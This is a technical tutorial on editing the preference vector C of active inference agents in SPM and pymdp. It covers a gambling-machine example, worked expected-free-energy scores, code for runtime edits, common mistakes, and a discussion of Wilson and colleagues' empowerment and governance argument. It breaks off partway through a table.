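# Editing the preference vector in active inference software (SPM and pymdp)

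## The agent, its preference vector and how it scores a plan

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that treats all three as kinds of probabilistic inference. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, above all from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. An agent has a model of how its surroundings produce its observations. It uses this model to infer the state of its surroundings from those observations, then acts to bring about outcomes that the model marks as preferred. Most applications have been in cognitive neuroscience, where researchers use such agents to model how humans and animals choose under uncertainty, but *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) also lists work in psychiatry, control theory, reinforcement learning and engineering.

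In the discrete version of the theory, time moves in steps, and states, observations and actions all come from finite lists. The preference vector, or C, encodes the agent's goals. For each type of observation, it holds a list of numbers giving how strongly the agent prefers each possible outcome, on a logarithmic scale. Because C is a separate part of the model, a programmer can overwrite its values in an existing agent without rebuilding or retraining it. The effect of this runtime edit depends on where C enters the agent's calculations and what the agent adds to it there.

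SPM and pymdp both carry out these calculations. SPM (Statistical Parametric Mapping) is a MATLAB library for analysing brain-imaging data. Its DEM toolbox contains routines for simulating active inference agents, and the main one, `spm_MDP_VB_X.m`, runs a whole simulation in a single function. pymdp is an open-source Python library by Heins and colleagues that splits the same work into separate steps, which a user can call in any order or skip. According to its *Release Notes*, pymdp has run on JAX, a library for fast array computation and automatic differentiation, since version 1.0.0. The older NumPy code is still available as `pymdp.legacy`.

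### A model made of five arrays

Both packages describe the agent's world as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each time step the world is in some hidden state. The next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and the agent's action, which makes the process Markovian. It is partially observable because the agent never sees the state itself, only observations whose probabilities depend on it.

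All of this belongs to the agent's own model, which can be wrong. Heins and colleagues keep that model separate from the environment that returns the observations, and the two need not match.

A gambling machine is in one of two equally likely contexts, good or bad, and the agent cannot see which. A play wins with probability 0.8 in the good context and 0.2 in the bad one, and otherwise loses. The agent evaluates two policies, which are candidate sequences of actions. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" usually means a rule that maps states to actions.) Each policy here is one action long. One plays the machine. The other reads a hint, which always reveals the context, and the payout for that step is "nothing". This example is a simplified variant of the two-armed bandit that Heins builds in *Tutorial 2* to introduce pymdp's agents, where the agent chooses between two arms and believes the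 hint is right only 70% of the time.

Five arrays hold the model.

| Array | What it holds | In the machine example |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | Playing: win 0.8, loss 0.2 in the good context, the reverse in the bad one. Reading: the hint names the context with probability 1 |
| B, transitions | Probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | The context never changes; the action decides whether the agent is at the machine or at the hint |
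| C, preferences | Log-preference for each possible outcome | Payout: nothing 0, win 1, loss −1. Hint: 0 for every reading |
| D, initial beliefs | Probability of each hidden state at the start | Good 0.5, bad 0.5 |
| E, habit prior | Probability of each policy, whatever its predicted outcomes | Play 0.5, hint 0.5 |

Observations usually come in several types at once, called modalities, and hidden states divide into factors. The machine example has two modalities, the payout and the hint, and two factors, the context and the agent's position. In pymdp, the arrays A and C have one entry per modality, while B and D have one per factor. So C contains a list for the payout and a list for the hint, but none for the context. This agent therefore has preferences only about what it will observe, not about whether the machine is in its good or bad state.

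The theory also allows preferences over hidden states, as *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) points out, and some published formulas for the agent's score use them. The C array in pymdp holds preferences over outcomes.

### From an observation to an action

The agent runs the same loop at every time step. First it infers the hidden state. It takes its beliefs from the previous step, carries them forward through B using the action it has just taken, and multiplies the result by the probability that A gives to the new observation in each state:

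q(sₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) q(sₜ₋₁)

This is Bayes' rule. An agent that starts from even odds, plays the machine and wins now gives the good context a probability of 0.8. With larger models the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so the packages use approximations. pymdp's default method updates beliefs about the current step only, while SPM passes messages between past, present and future steps. Heins and colleagues warn that a pymdp agent will reproduce the behaviour of `spm_MDP_VB_X.m` exactly only if the user switches it to message passing across time steps, so two agents with identical arrays can differ a little between packages.

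Next the agent predicts what it would observe under each policy. It pushes its current beliefs through B, once for each action in the policy, to get the states it expects, and then through A to get the outcomes it expects:

q(o | π) = Σ p(o | s) q(s | π)

If the agent plays, its predicted probability of winning is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it reads the hint, the payout will certainly be "nothing" and the two readings are equally likely.

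Third, the agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better. C enters the loop at this step. Since version 1.0.0, pymdp has reported the negative of G, `neg_efe`, where higher is better.

Fourth, it turns the scores into probabilities, the policy posterior:

Q(π) = softmax( ln E − γG )

The softmax function exponentiates each entry and divides by the total. The policy precision γ (gamma) multiplies the whole score, so a large value makes the agent commit to the best policy and a value near zero leaves it following its habits. SPM writes γ as 1/β and can infer it during the trial. Published versions of this formula often include another term, F, which measures how badly each policy fits the observations so far. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, leave F out of their main account because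 it matters only in special cases. At the machine, both policies share the same past, so F is the same for both and cancels.

Last, the agent acts, though published descriptions differ on how it chooses its action. In van Oostrum and colleagues' description, the agent draws a policy at random from the policy posterior and carries out its first action. Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all policies that share the same next action and take the action with the largest sum. pymdp computes the same sums, then either takes the action with the largest or draws one at random, with a second parameter, the action precision α (alpha), setting how random the draw is. In *Active Inference*, the paper that set out the process theory behind SPM's routines, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) have the agent average its predicted next outcome over all policies and choose the action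 most likely to produce it. All of these rules use the policy posterior, or predictions weighted by it, and none refers to C directly.

### Two ways of writing the score

The first form of G has a part for goals and a part for learning:

G(π) = − ( pragmatic value + information gain )

Pragmatic value is the average log-preference of the outcomes predicted under the policy, Σ q(o | π) ln p_C(o), where p_C is the probability distribution that C encodes. It is also called utility or extrinsic value. In code, it is the dot product of the predicted outcome probabilities and C.

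Information gain, or epistemic value, measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change. For each possible outcome, the agent works out what it would then believe and takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its present prediction to that new belief. A KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The agent then averages these divergences over the possible outcomes. If it is also learning the contents of A or B, a further term rewards policies that would help it learn them. In the machine example, the agent already knows both arrays.

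The second form splits the same quantity elsewhere:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence between the predicted outcomes and the preferred ones, KL( q(o | π) ‖ p_C(o) ). Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, Σ q(s | π) H[ p(o | s) ], where H is entropy. For example, a machine that wins 80% of the time in a known context is still ambiguous, because knowing the context doesn't settle whether it will win.

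The two forms look as though they reward different things, and the step that connects them is short. Information gain is the mutual information between states and outcomes, and mutual information is symmetric: what outcomes reveal about states equals what states reveal about outcomes. So

information gain = H[ q(o | π) ] − Σ q(s | π) H[ p(o | s) ]

which is the total uncertainty about the outcome minus the ambiguity. Putting this into the first form gives

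G(π) = − H[ q(o | π) ] − Σ q(o | π) ln p_C(o) + ambiguity

and the first two terms on the right are exactly the KL divergence that defines risk. van Oostrum and colleagues give the full proof. The identity needs the agent to compute its predicted outcomes from A, as in the second step of the loop, and to use the same A when it works out what it would believe after each outcome. If the imagined beliefs are only approximate, a further error term appears, and Heins and colleagues say openly that pymdp assumes it to be zero.

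The two forms agree for any C, because C enters both through the same expression, the average of ln p_C over predicted outcomes. Agreement is harder to achieve when preferences over hidden states are included. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, collect four formulations from the literature, the two above and two that involve preferred states, and find a single definition that yields all four. However, nobody has yet justified that definition from more basic principles, and it allows only those preferences over outcomes that A could produce from some distribution over states. The preferences in the machine example don't meet this condition. They make a win about 7.4 times as probable as a loss under p_C, but no mixture of good and bad contexts produces a ratio of wins to losses above 4 to 1. A second definition in the same paper has a known justification,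 but it yields only the two formulations that involve preferred states, so it doesn't cover the one that pymdp computes.

The score is therefore better regarded as a modelling choice than as a necessary consequence of the mathematics of inference. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives action in discrete models by standard approximation methods, without expected free energy. This makes little practical difference to an edit to C, since an agent in SPM or pymdp ranks its policies by the G in the code, however G is derived. However, results about these agents are specific to this score.

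### What a number in C means

Reinforcement learning specifies goals through a reward function, and the agent should collect as much reward as possible. The entries of C look like rewards but behave differently, because each is the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. Applying softmax to C recovers the distribution p_C(o) = softmax(C). For the machine's payout, the entries 0 (nothing), 1 (a win) and −1 (a loss) become probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.

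Because the scale is logarithmic, a gap of 1 between two entries makes one outcome e times (about 2.72 times) as preferred as the other. The gap of 2 between winning and losing gives e², the factor of 7.4 above. Friston and colleagues give their simulated rat a utility of 3 for a reward and 0 for a neutral outcome, and note that this makes the reward about 20 times as expected. Heins sets a reward at 2 and a loss at −4, a gap of 6, which makes the reward about 400 times as preferred as the loss.

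The two scales are easy to confuse. In their maze example, van Oostrum and colleagues give reward, no reward and loss the unnormalised probabilities 3, 2 and 1, so reward is 1.5 times as preferred as no reward. Entering the same numbers in C would make it 2.72 times as preferred.

Adding a constant to every entry of C in one modality doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the softmax removes it. Multiplying every entry by a constant changes how much preferences matter relative to information gain. This is because an active inference agent adds its log-preferences to an information gain, and both are in nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as the pragmatic value the agent gains by moving from one certain outcome to another that it prefers twice as much. An agent that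 only maximised expected reward, by contrast, would rank its options the same way if all rewards doubled.

Oddly, active inference also treats a preference as a probability. The agent's model assigns high probability to the outcomes it prefers, and the agent acts to make that prediction come true. In an example from Heins and colleagues, a model that assigns high probability to observing a body temperature of 37 degrees has its preferences fulfilled when that observation arrives. Champion and colleagues warn that this usage is ambiguous, because papers write P(o) both for the preferred distribution and for the probability that the model, taken at face value, gives to an observation. The two distributions differ. An agent about to play the machine predicts a win with probability 0.5, while p_C gives a win 0.665. The prediction shifts whenever the agent learns something about the context, whereas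 C ordinarily stays fixed during a run.

pymdp gives an agent a uniform C if the user supplies no preferences, and the agent in its *Quickstart (JAX)* also has a uniform C. Such an agent still acts with some purpose because the score still includes the information term.

### The baseline scores

Pragmatic value is zero for both policies at the machine. Playing leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, so its pragmatic value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Reading the hint produces the outcome "nothing", whose log-preference is 0, and a hint observation, about which the agent has no preference.

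The hint provides more information than playing does. If the agent plays and wins, its belief in the good context rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. A loss lowers the belief to 0.2, which gives the same divergence, so the average gain is also 0.193 nats. The hint makes the agent certain of the context whichever reading appears, a gain of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, which is the most it can learn about the context.

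| In nats, using C as typed | Play | Read the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Risk | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Ambiguity | 0.500 | 0 |
| G, from either pair | −0.193 | −0.693 |

The hint's G is lower by 0.500 nats. Both forms of the score give this difference, but for different reasons. In the first form, the hint scores better because it is more informative. In the second, the two policies carry the same risk, and the hint scores better because the machine is noisy. Even if the agent knew the context, it would still have 0.500 nats of uncertainty about the payout.

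The risk in the table is negative, which a KL divergence cannot be, because the entries of C are relative and do not form a proper distribution. Normalising them subtracts 1.408 from every log-preference in the payout list and 1.099 from every one in the hint list, if that list has three entries (no hint, good, bad). The risk then becomes 1.813 for both policies, and G becomes 2.313 for playing and 1.813 for the hint, so the gap is still 0.500. If two programs give different raw values of G, the reason may be that only one of them normalises C, not that the agents differ.

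With a flat habit prior and γ = 1, the gap gives the hint a probability of 0.62. At γ = 16, the default in the pymdp functions that Heins and colleagues describe, the probability rises to 0.9997. At γ = 1, an E array that gave playing a prior probability of 0.62 would cancel the hint's advantage, and a higher prior would outweigh it, because ln E enters the same sum as G.

The preferences are balanced here and don't affect the choice, so an agent with a flat C would have the same gap of 0.500. They begin to matter once the agent knows the context. After a reading of "good", neither policy would give the agent more information, playing has a pragmatic value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the score favours playing by 0.6. After a reading of "bad", it favours staying away by the same amount.

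Friston and colleagues obtained this pattern in a full simulation. Their rat starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm that shows which. It can make two moves and cannot leave a side arm once it has entered. The reward changed sides between the first trials and then stayed in the same arm. For about the first 20 of the 32 trials, the rat went to the cue and then collected the reward. By then, learning its initial beliefs D had made it confident enough about the reward's location that the cue added little information. It began to go straight to the reward, even though its preferences were the same in every trial.

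## How the edit is made in SPM and in pymdp

Editing C takes only a few lines of code in either package, but the packages read C at different times, which determines how soon a new value can affect behaviour. Each example below edits the gambling machine model, raising the preference for a win from 1 to 3 and leaving "nothing" at 0 and a loss at −1. The payout is the model's first modality, and its outcomes are in the order nothing, win, loss. A win is therefore entry 2 in MATLAB, where indexing starts at one, and entry 1 in Python, where it starts at zero.

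### SPM reads C at the start of a trial

An SPM agent is a MATLAB structure whose fields hold the arrays. The user passes it to `spm_MDP_VB_X.m` and gets back a structure with the results. Editing C means changing the field before the call:

```matlab
mdp.C{1}(2,:) = 3;            % payout, win, every time step
OUT = spm_MDP_VB_X(mdp);
```

The MATLAB scripts that accompany Smith, Friston and Whyte's tutorial on active inference modelling include a simplified, heavily commented version of the SPM routine. This script copies C out of the structure, adds 1/32 to every entry, and replaces each column with the logarithm of its softmax. It then starts the loop over time steps in which the agent observes, infers and acts. SPM's general softmax function, *spm_softmax.m* (Friston, 2008), also normalises each column of a matrix separately.

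Each column of `C` holds the preferences for one time step of the trial. SPM also accepts a single column if the preferences stay the same throughout, but the simplified script reads one column per step and stops with an error if any are missing. A model structure can also contain a lower-case field `c`, which holds the counts from which an agent learns its preferences. If it does, the user should check that the routine still takes its preferences from `C`.

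For several trials, the user builds an array of structures, each with its own C. A change between trials can therefore go in before the run begins:

```matlab
[MDP(1:32)] = deal(mdp);      % 32 trials, all with the old C
for i = 17:32
    MDP(i).C{1}(2,:) = 3;     % new preference from trial 17 onwards
end
OUT = spm_MDP_VB_X(MDP);
```

Smith and colleagues also provide a routine that fits an agent to a person's choices by repeatedly editing C. For each candidate value of how much the person likes winning or dislikes losing, the routine writes a new payout matrix into C, reruns the trials, and adds up the log-probabilities of the actions the person took. In that matrix, the entry for a win at the third step is half the entry for a win at the second, so an agent that uses a move to get a hint gives up part of the value of winning.

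Once the trial is running, nothing outside the function can change C. A change within a trial has to be in the columns from the start:

```matlab
%            t=1  t=2  t=3
mdp.C{1} = [  0    0    0      % nothing
              1    1    3      % win
             -1   -1   -1 ];   % loss
```

The agent plans around this scheduled change. At the first step, it already scores policies that run to the third step, using the third column for their last outcome, so it may put off playing until a win is worth more. The columns cannot represent a person whose tastes change without warning at the third step, because that person would behave differently at the first two. To model a mid-trial change that the agent doesn't foresee, a researcher has to modify the routine itself. Heins and colleagues cite the need to adapt parts of `spm_MDP_VB_X.m` by hand as one of their reasons for writing pymdp.

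### Legacy pymdp reads C whenever it scores policies

In the older NumPy version, the agent is an ordinary Python object and C is an attribute that the user can overwrite at any time:

```python
agent.C[0][1] = 3.0                  # payout, win
q_pi, G = agent.infer_policies()     # uses the new value
```

The agent keeps its current beliefs between calls, so the user can edit C at any point in the loop. The edit takes effect the next time the agent scores its policies. If the user changes C after `infer_policies()` but before `sample_action()`, the next action still follows the old preferences, because the agent samples it from probabilities it has already computed. The agent's earlier plans do not allow for a change made this way, as they would for one set in a column of C in SPM.

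According to pymdp's *Control*, the reference page for the legacy scoring functions, C holds relative log-probabilities, and the code applies a softmax to them before it computes expected utility. The array itself keeps the numbers the user typed. In a typical case, the code for the multi-armed bandit in the pymdp repository fills C with zeros, then sets the reward to 1 and the punishment to −1 in the second of three modalities.

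A NumPy array built from whole numbers, such as `np.array([0, 1, -1])`, stores only whole numbers, so assigning 2.5 to one of its entries silently stores 2. An in-place change also affects every variable that refers to the same array, so editing one agent can also alter a second agent built from the same C. Calling `.copy()` on C doesn't prevent this, because it copies only the outer container and the agents still share the arrays inside. `copy.deepcopy` copies those arrays too.

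### pymdp 1.0.0 returns a new agent

In the JAX version, the agent is a module from Equinox, a library that treats objects as fixed collections of arrays. Code does not modify such an object but produces an updated copy. pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration* tells users to avoid assignments such as `agent.A = new_A` and to call `eqx.tree_at` instead. Its examples replace A and B, and the same pattern works for C:

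```python
import equinox as eqx

payout, hint = agent.C
new_C = [payout.at[..., 1].set(3.0), hint]
edited = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
```

After these lines, `edited` has the new preference and `agent` still has the old one. This makes comparisons easy. The JAX agent no longer stores its beliefs, and the user passes them to `infer_policies` at each call, so both agents can score the same policies from exactly the same beliefs:

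```python
q_old, score_old = agent.infer_policies(qs)
q_new, score_new = edited.infer_policies(qs)
```

The three dots in `.at[..., 1]` cover the batch axis. A JAX agent can represent many agents running in parallel, so most of its arrays have an extra leading dimension with one slice per agent. Even a single agent has this dimension, with length 1, so the payout list of three entries has the shape (1, 3). The constructor adds the batch axis to A and B if the user leaves it out. `eqx.tree_at` does not run the constructor again, so a replacement C is not checked and must already have the right shape.

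The batch axis is useful for studying edits. With `batch_size=3`, the following line gives three otherwise identical agents win preferences of 1, 2 and 3:

```python
payout = payout.at[:, 1].set(jnp.array([1., 2., 3.]))
```

C can also vary over time in this version. According to the reference for pymdp's control module, each modality's preferences have either one entry per outcome or the shape (policy length, number of outcomes), and the code picks the row by planning step. Planning steps are counted from the present, so each time the agent plans, the first row applies to the next outcome, the second row to the one after it, and so on. In SPM, the third column applies only to the third step of the trial. Raising the value of a win in the third row in pymdp therefore makes a win three steps ahead more attractive than an immediate one at every step of the trial, rather than changing the preference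 only at step three.

#### Compiled functions and rollout()

JAX gets its speed from compiling functions the first time they run. pymdp's migration guide distinguishes the agent's arrays from its static fields, which include the model's dimensions, how its parts depend on each other, and settings such as the number of policies. Changing a static field makes JAX recompile methods such as `infer_states` and `infer_policies`. Changing the values in C does not cause recompilation as long as the array keeps its shape and data type. Switching from one row of preferences to one row per planning step changes the shape, so JAX compiles again.

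A function that the user compiles can keep using an old agent if it reads the variable `agent` from outside the function instead of taking the agent as an argument. JAX builds that agent's arrays into the compiled code on the first call, so later assigning an edited agent to the same name has no effect on the function and raises no error. A function that takes the agent as an argument uses whichever agent it receives.

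pymdp 1.0.0 also provides `rollout()`, which compiles the whole loop of perception and action and runs it against an environment. An edit must go in before the call, as in SPM. Time-indexed preferences are no substitute, since they follow planning steps and not the clock of the run. To change C halfway, the user can write the loop out:

```python
for t in range(10):
    if t == 5:
        agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
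    qs = agent.infer_states(obs, empirical_prior=prior)
    q_pi, neg_efe = agent.infer_policies(qs)
    action = agent.sample_action(q_pi)
    prior = agent.update_empirical_prior(action, qs)
    obs = observe(action)            # the user's own environment
```

### Raw or normalised preferences

The simplified SPM script and legacy pymdp both turn C into proper log-probabilities before using it. For version 1.0.0, the documentation is less explicit. The entry for `compute_expected_utility` in the pymdp reference describes C as prior preferences and mentions no softmax, whereas the pymdp entry for the legacy function states that the code applies one. This suggests that the JAX version uses the numbers as typed. A direct test on the installed version settles the matter:

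```python
from pymdp.control import compute_expected_utility

compute_expected_utility([jnp.array([0., 1., 0.])],    # a certain win
                         [jnp.array([0., 1., -1.])])   # C as typed
```

A result of 1.0 means that the function uses raw values. A result of −0.408 means that it normalises them.

The two conventions lead to the same choices. Normalising a list of preferences subtracts one number from every entry, the normaliser Z:

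ln p_C(o) = C(o) − Z, where Z = ln Σ exp C(o)

The predicted outcome probabilities add up to 1, so a policy's pragmatic value at one step falls by exactly Z, whatever the policy predicts:

Σ q(o | π) [ C(o) − Z ] = Σ q(o | π) C(o) − Z

Each further step and each further modality subtracts its own normaliser. The total, K, depends on C and on the number of steps, but not on what happens under the policy, so the scores of all policies of the same length fall by the same amount. When the agent turns scores into probabilities, this subtraction becomes a common factor exp(−γK) in the weight of every policy, and dividing by the sum of the weights removes it. This holds for any policy precision and any habit prior. The 1/32 in the script by Smith and colleagues has no effect on behaviour for the same reason.

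SPM can adjust the policy precision during a trial, and the constant has no effect there either. In the script Smith and colleagues wrote to show these updates, the correction to the precision is the difference between two sets of policy probabilities, multiplied by −G and summed. Each set adds up to 1, so the differences add up to 0 and a constant in G cancels out.

The edit to the machine shows what happens to the numbers.

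| In nats | Win = 1 | Win = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser of the payout list | 1.408 | 3.066 |
| Normalised preference for nothing | −1.408 | −3.066 |
| Normalised preference for a win | −0.408 | −0.066 |
| Normalised preference for a loss | −2.408 | −4.066 |
| neg_efe of playing, raw C | 0.193 | 1.193 |
| neg_efe of the hint, raw C | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| neg_efe of playing, normalised C | −2.313 | −2.972 |
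| neg_efe of the hint, normalised C | −1.813 | −3.471 |
| Playing minus the hint, either way | −0.500 | 0.500 |

The user changed only the entry for a win, but the normalised preferences for "nothing" and for a loss both fell by 1.658, because the more strongly preferred win now takes up more of the total probability and leaves less for them. The difference between those two preferences is still exactly 1.

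The scores can mislead in the same way. With normalised preferences, the edit makes playing the better option even though its score drops from −2.313 to −2.972, because the score for the hint drops further. The difference between the two moves from 0.500 in favour of the hint to 0.500 in favour of playing. With raw preferences, the score for playing rises by 1 and the score for the hint does not change.

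Raw values of G from before and after an edit are therefore not comparable if the software normalises C. Differences between policies are, and the user can predict how far they will move. For policies of one step:

change in difference = Σ [ new C(o) − old C(o) ] × [ q(o | π₁) − q(o | π₂) ]

For the machine this is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. A user who needs absolute scores can add the normaliser back once per step. With three-step policies, the edit would lower every normalised score by 4.975 through the normaliser alone.

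### Cases where the constant matters

The argument above relies on the agent comparing policies only with one another. A rule that compares a score with a fixed number breaks this condition. pymdp's *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task* tests the default planner, which scores all policies in parallel, against sophisticated inference, which searches a tree of possible futures and works out what the agent would believe and do after each observation. The settings for that search include `neg_efe_stop_threshold`, a cut-off on the score. Suppose the cut-off is −2. With normalised preferences, the edit moves the hint from above the cut-off to below it, although the user changed nothing about the hint. With raw preferences, both options stay above the cut-off throughout. However, adding a constant to every entry of a raw C can also move scores across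 the cut-off.

Policies of different lengths are another exception. Each extra step subtracts another normaliser, so with normalised preferences a step that yields "nothing" lowers a policy's score by 1.408 before the edit and by 3.066 after it. With raw preferences, the step leaves the score unchanged. pymdp's `construct_policies` makes all policies the same length, so the problem arises only in custom code or in a search that can stop some branches early.

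Converting preferences to probabilities and back can also weaken very strong aversions. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so code that converts probabilities back into logarithms often adds a tiny number first. Smith and colleagues add e⁻¹⁶ in their message-passing example and 0.01 in their solutions to the tutorial's exercises. Adding e⁻¹⁶ to preference probabilities limits how strong an aversion can be, while raw values have no such limit. If a user sets a loss to −20 and leaves a win at 1, the two differ by 21 as typed but only by about 15.7 after the conversion.

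### Common mistakes

The sign of G depends on the code. In the scripts by Smith and colleagues, G is the expected free energy. In the pymdp documentation, it is another name for `neg_efe`, the negative of that quantity. Legacy pymdp already returned the negative under the name G, so version 1.0.0 changed only the name. In one example from Smith and colleagues, the second of five policies has a G of 9.51 and the others have about 12.5. With a precision of 1 and equal habits, the second policy gets a probability of 0.83. Code that treated these numbers as `neg_efe` would give it 0.01.

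Mistakes with axes often produce no error message. SPM puts outcomes in rows and time in columns, and pymdp does the reverse. The payout matrix that Smith and colleagues use for fitting has three rows (nothing, loss, win) and three columns, so transposing it doesn't change its shape. If a user copies it into a pymdp agent with three-step policies without transposing it, pymdp uses the last row, which contains SPM's win values, as the preferences for the third planning step. The win value from SPM's second step becomes the preference for a loss, and the smaller win value from SPM's third step becomes the preference for a win, so the agent prefers losing at that step.

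The batch axis can cause a similar mistake. For a single agent, `payout.at[1].set(3.0)` refers to a second agent that doesn't exist. JAX skips updates outside an array's bounds by default, so the line has no effect. In a batch of three agents, the same line sets all three of the second agent's outcomes to 3, which leaves that agent with no preference among payouts.

Some users enter probabilities where the code needs log-preferences. Entering the machine's preferred probabilities of 0.665 for a win and 0.090 for a loss directly into C makes a win only 1.8 times as preferred as a loss, instead of 7.4 times. Taking their logarithms first fixes this. The mistake has no effect when preferences are uniform, because any list of equal numbers expresses indifference. The example in the pymdp repository's README therefore works even though it fills C with equal probabilities.

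One teaching script by Smith and colleagues instead defines C as probabilities, 1 and 0, and takes the logarithm itself after adding e⁻¹⁶. The script compares a policy that produces the preferred outcome 82% of the time with one that produces it half the time, and their risks differ by 4.90 nats. If 1 and 0 were treated as log-preferences, the difference would be 0.10 nats. A user who copies preferences from one script to another therefore needs to check whether the C array in each holds probabilities or log-preferences.

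An edit can also end up in the wrong copy. MATLAB copies a structure when code assigns it to a new variable, so changing `mdp` after `deal` has filled the array of trials leaves those trials with the old preferences. In pymdp 1.0.0, the usual mistake is to create `edited` but keep calling `agent`. During learning, `infer_parameters` also returns a new agent, so if the user edits C in one copy and updates A or B in another, neither has both changes. The safest habit is to assign every result back to the same name and keep the original under a separate one. The user can then check the edit by scoring the same beliefs with both agents. At the machine, the difference between playing and the hint should change by exactly 1. If it doesn't change at all, the edit never reached the agent that is choosing.

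## The view that an edit changes goals and leaves beliefs alone

Scoring the same beliefs with the old agent and the edited one is a fair comparison only if the edit doesn't change those beliefs. On one view it never does, because C holds what the agent wants and the other arrays hold what it takes to be true, so a programmer can overwrite C without affecting the rest. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) defends this separation and draws conclusions from it about how people should govern capable agents.

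### Beliefs and desires as separate parts of the model

Wilson and colleagues start from Donald Davidson's philosophy of action and count a system as an agent if its actions are intentional, rational and explainable. Intentional actions come from the system's own beliefs and desires, and rational ones follow from its understanding of the world. An action is explainable if an observer can trace it to the beliefs and desires that caused it.

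This view relies on a distinction between beliefs and desires from the tradition of David Hume. An agent should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but when the world doesn't match a desire, the agent should act to change the world. In a discrete active inference agent, the probabilities over hidden states and model parameters serve as beliefs, and the prior preferences over observations serve as desires. The agent can therefore represent that it is in one situation while wanting an observation it has not yet had.

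Wilson and colleagues side with theorists who keep desires as a separate category, but acknowledge that others disagree. Because C encodes a probability distribution, the agent could instead have only predictions, some of them optimistic. The gambling machine supports Wilson and colleagues' position. Raising the log-preference for a win from 1 to 3 raises the probability of a win under the preferred distribution from 0.665 to 0.936. The agent still predicts that it will win half the time if it plays, which it could not do if it had only one kind of expectation.

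The separation also makes behaviour easier to explain. In Wilson and colleagues' account, the agent updates its beliefs, scores its policies using its preferences, selects a policy, and acts. An observer can inspect the numbers at each step, which is much harder with a neural network trained end to end. They argue that because the agent always minimises expected free energy, any strange behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model. If they are right, someone who finds an agent with accurate beliefs doing the wrong thing can look for the fault in C and correct it without retraining anything else.

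They go further on governance, arguing that only physical constraints can control an agent with no influence over what it observes, and that as an agent gains influence, effective control has to shift from outside constraints to its prior preferences.

### What the T-maze measures

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small T-maze. One side arm contains cheese and the other a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which side it is on. The agent can go left, go right or go to the cue. It has four possible observations: cheese, shock and the two readings of the cue. The agent cannot leave a side arm once it enters, so it gets the same observation whatever it does next.

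The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't plan to use the cue to find the cheese later. It visits the cue anyway, because the reading gives it one bit of information (0.693 nats) and the score rewards information regardless of its later use.

At each stage they calculate the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what it will observe:

Empowerment = max I(Aₜ ; Oₜ₊₁), over all probability distributions p(aₜ)

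*I* is the mutual information between the action and the next observation. In this maze, any two actions lead either to the same predicted observations or to entirely different ones, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions the agent can tell apart by their results.

| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2: the cue, or either side arm | 1 bit |
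| Inside a side arm | 1: every action gives the same observation | 0 bits |
| After reading the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Left and right count as a single action at the start because each is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. After the cue, they count as separate actions. Wilson and colleagues treat the three values as signs of intermediate, low and high agency.

However, they never edit the preferences. The agent likes cheese and dislikes shocks throughout, and an edit would not change their measure in any of the three situations. The measure depends on what the agent expects each action to lead to and lets the choice of action vary freely, so it does not include the preference vector, C. They discuss a version that takes preferences into account, called actual empowerment, but set it aside as too narrow for their general claim. They later note that a cheese-loving agent, which always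 goes to the cue and then to the cheese, would always score zero on it. The three values also describe one agent in three situations, but the conclusion about governance is about agents of different kinds.

The maze does support the narrower claim that an edit to C can change the agent's choice between two actions only if they lead to different predicted observations. Inside a trap, all actions have the same pragmatic value under any C, so no edit can affect what the agent does. At the start, an edit can make the side arms more or less attractive than the cue, but it cannot make the agent prefer left to right. After the cue, swapping the values of cheese and shock would send the agent to the opposite arm. Empowerment therefore limits what an edit to C can achieve. Outside constraints need not weaken as empowerment rises, since a wall across the arm with the cheese would stop an agent whether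 or not it had read the cue.

The values also depend on how the programmer codes the observations. Wilson and colleagues warn that pymdp's T-maze has separate modalities for position, reward and context, which give 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to observations that no other action produces, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze to avoid this.

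The same problem led them to suggest changing the theory so that the agent seeks information only about modalities where it has preferences. This would undo part of the separation they defend, because giving the agent a preference in a previously neutral modality would change which information it seeks as well as which outcomes it prefers.

### Where C enters the calculation

pymdp does not currently link the two in this way. pymdp's reference pages list what each function receives, so a user can follow C through the whole loop.

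| Step | Function | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the current state | `infer_states` | Observations, prior beliefs, past actions |
| Predict the next state | `compute_expected_state` | Current beliefs, B, the action |
| Predict observations | `compute_expected_obs` | Predicted states, A |
| Information gain about states | `compute_info_gain` | Predicted states and observations, A |
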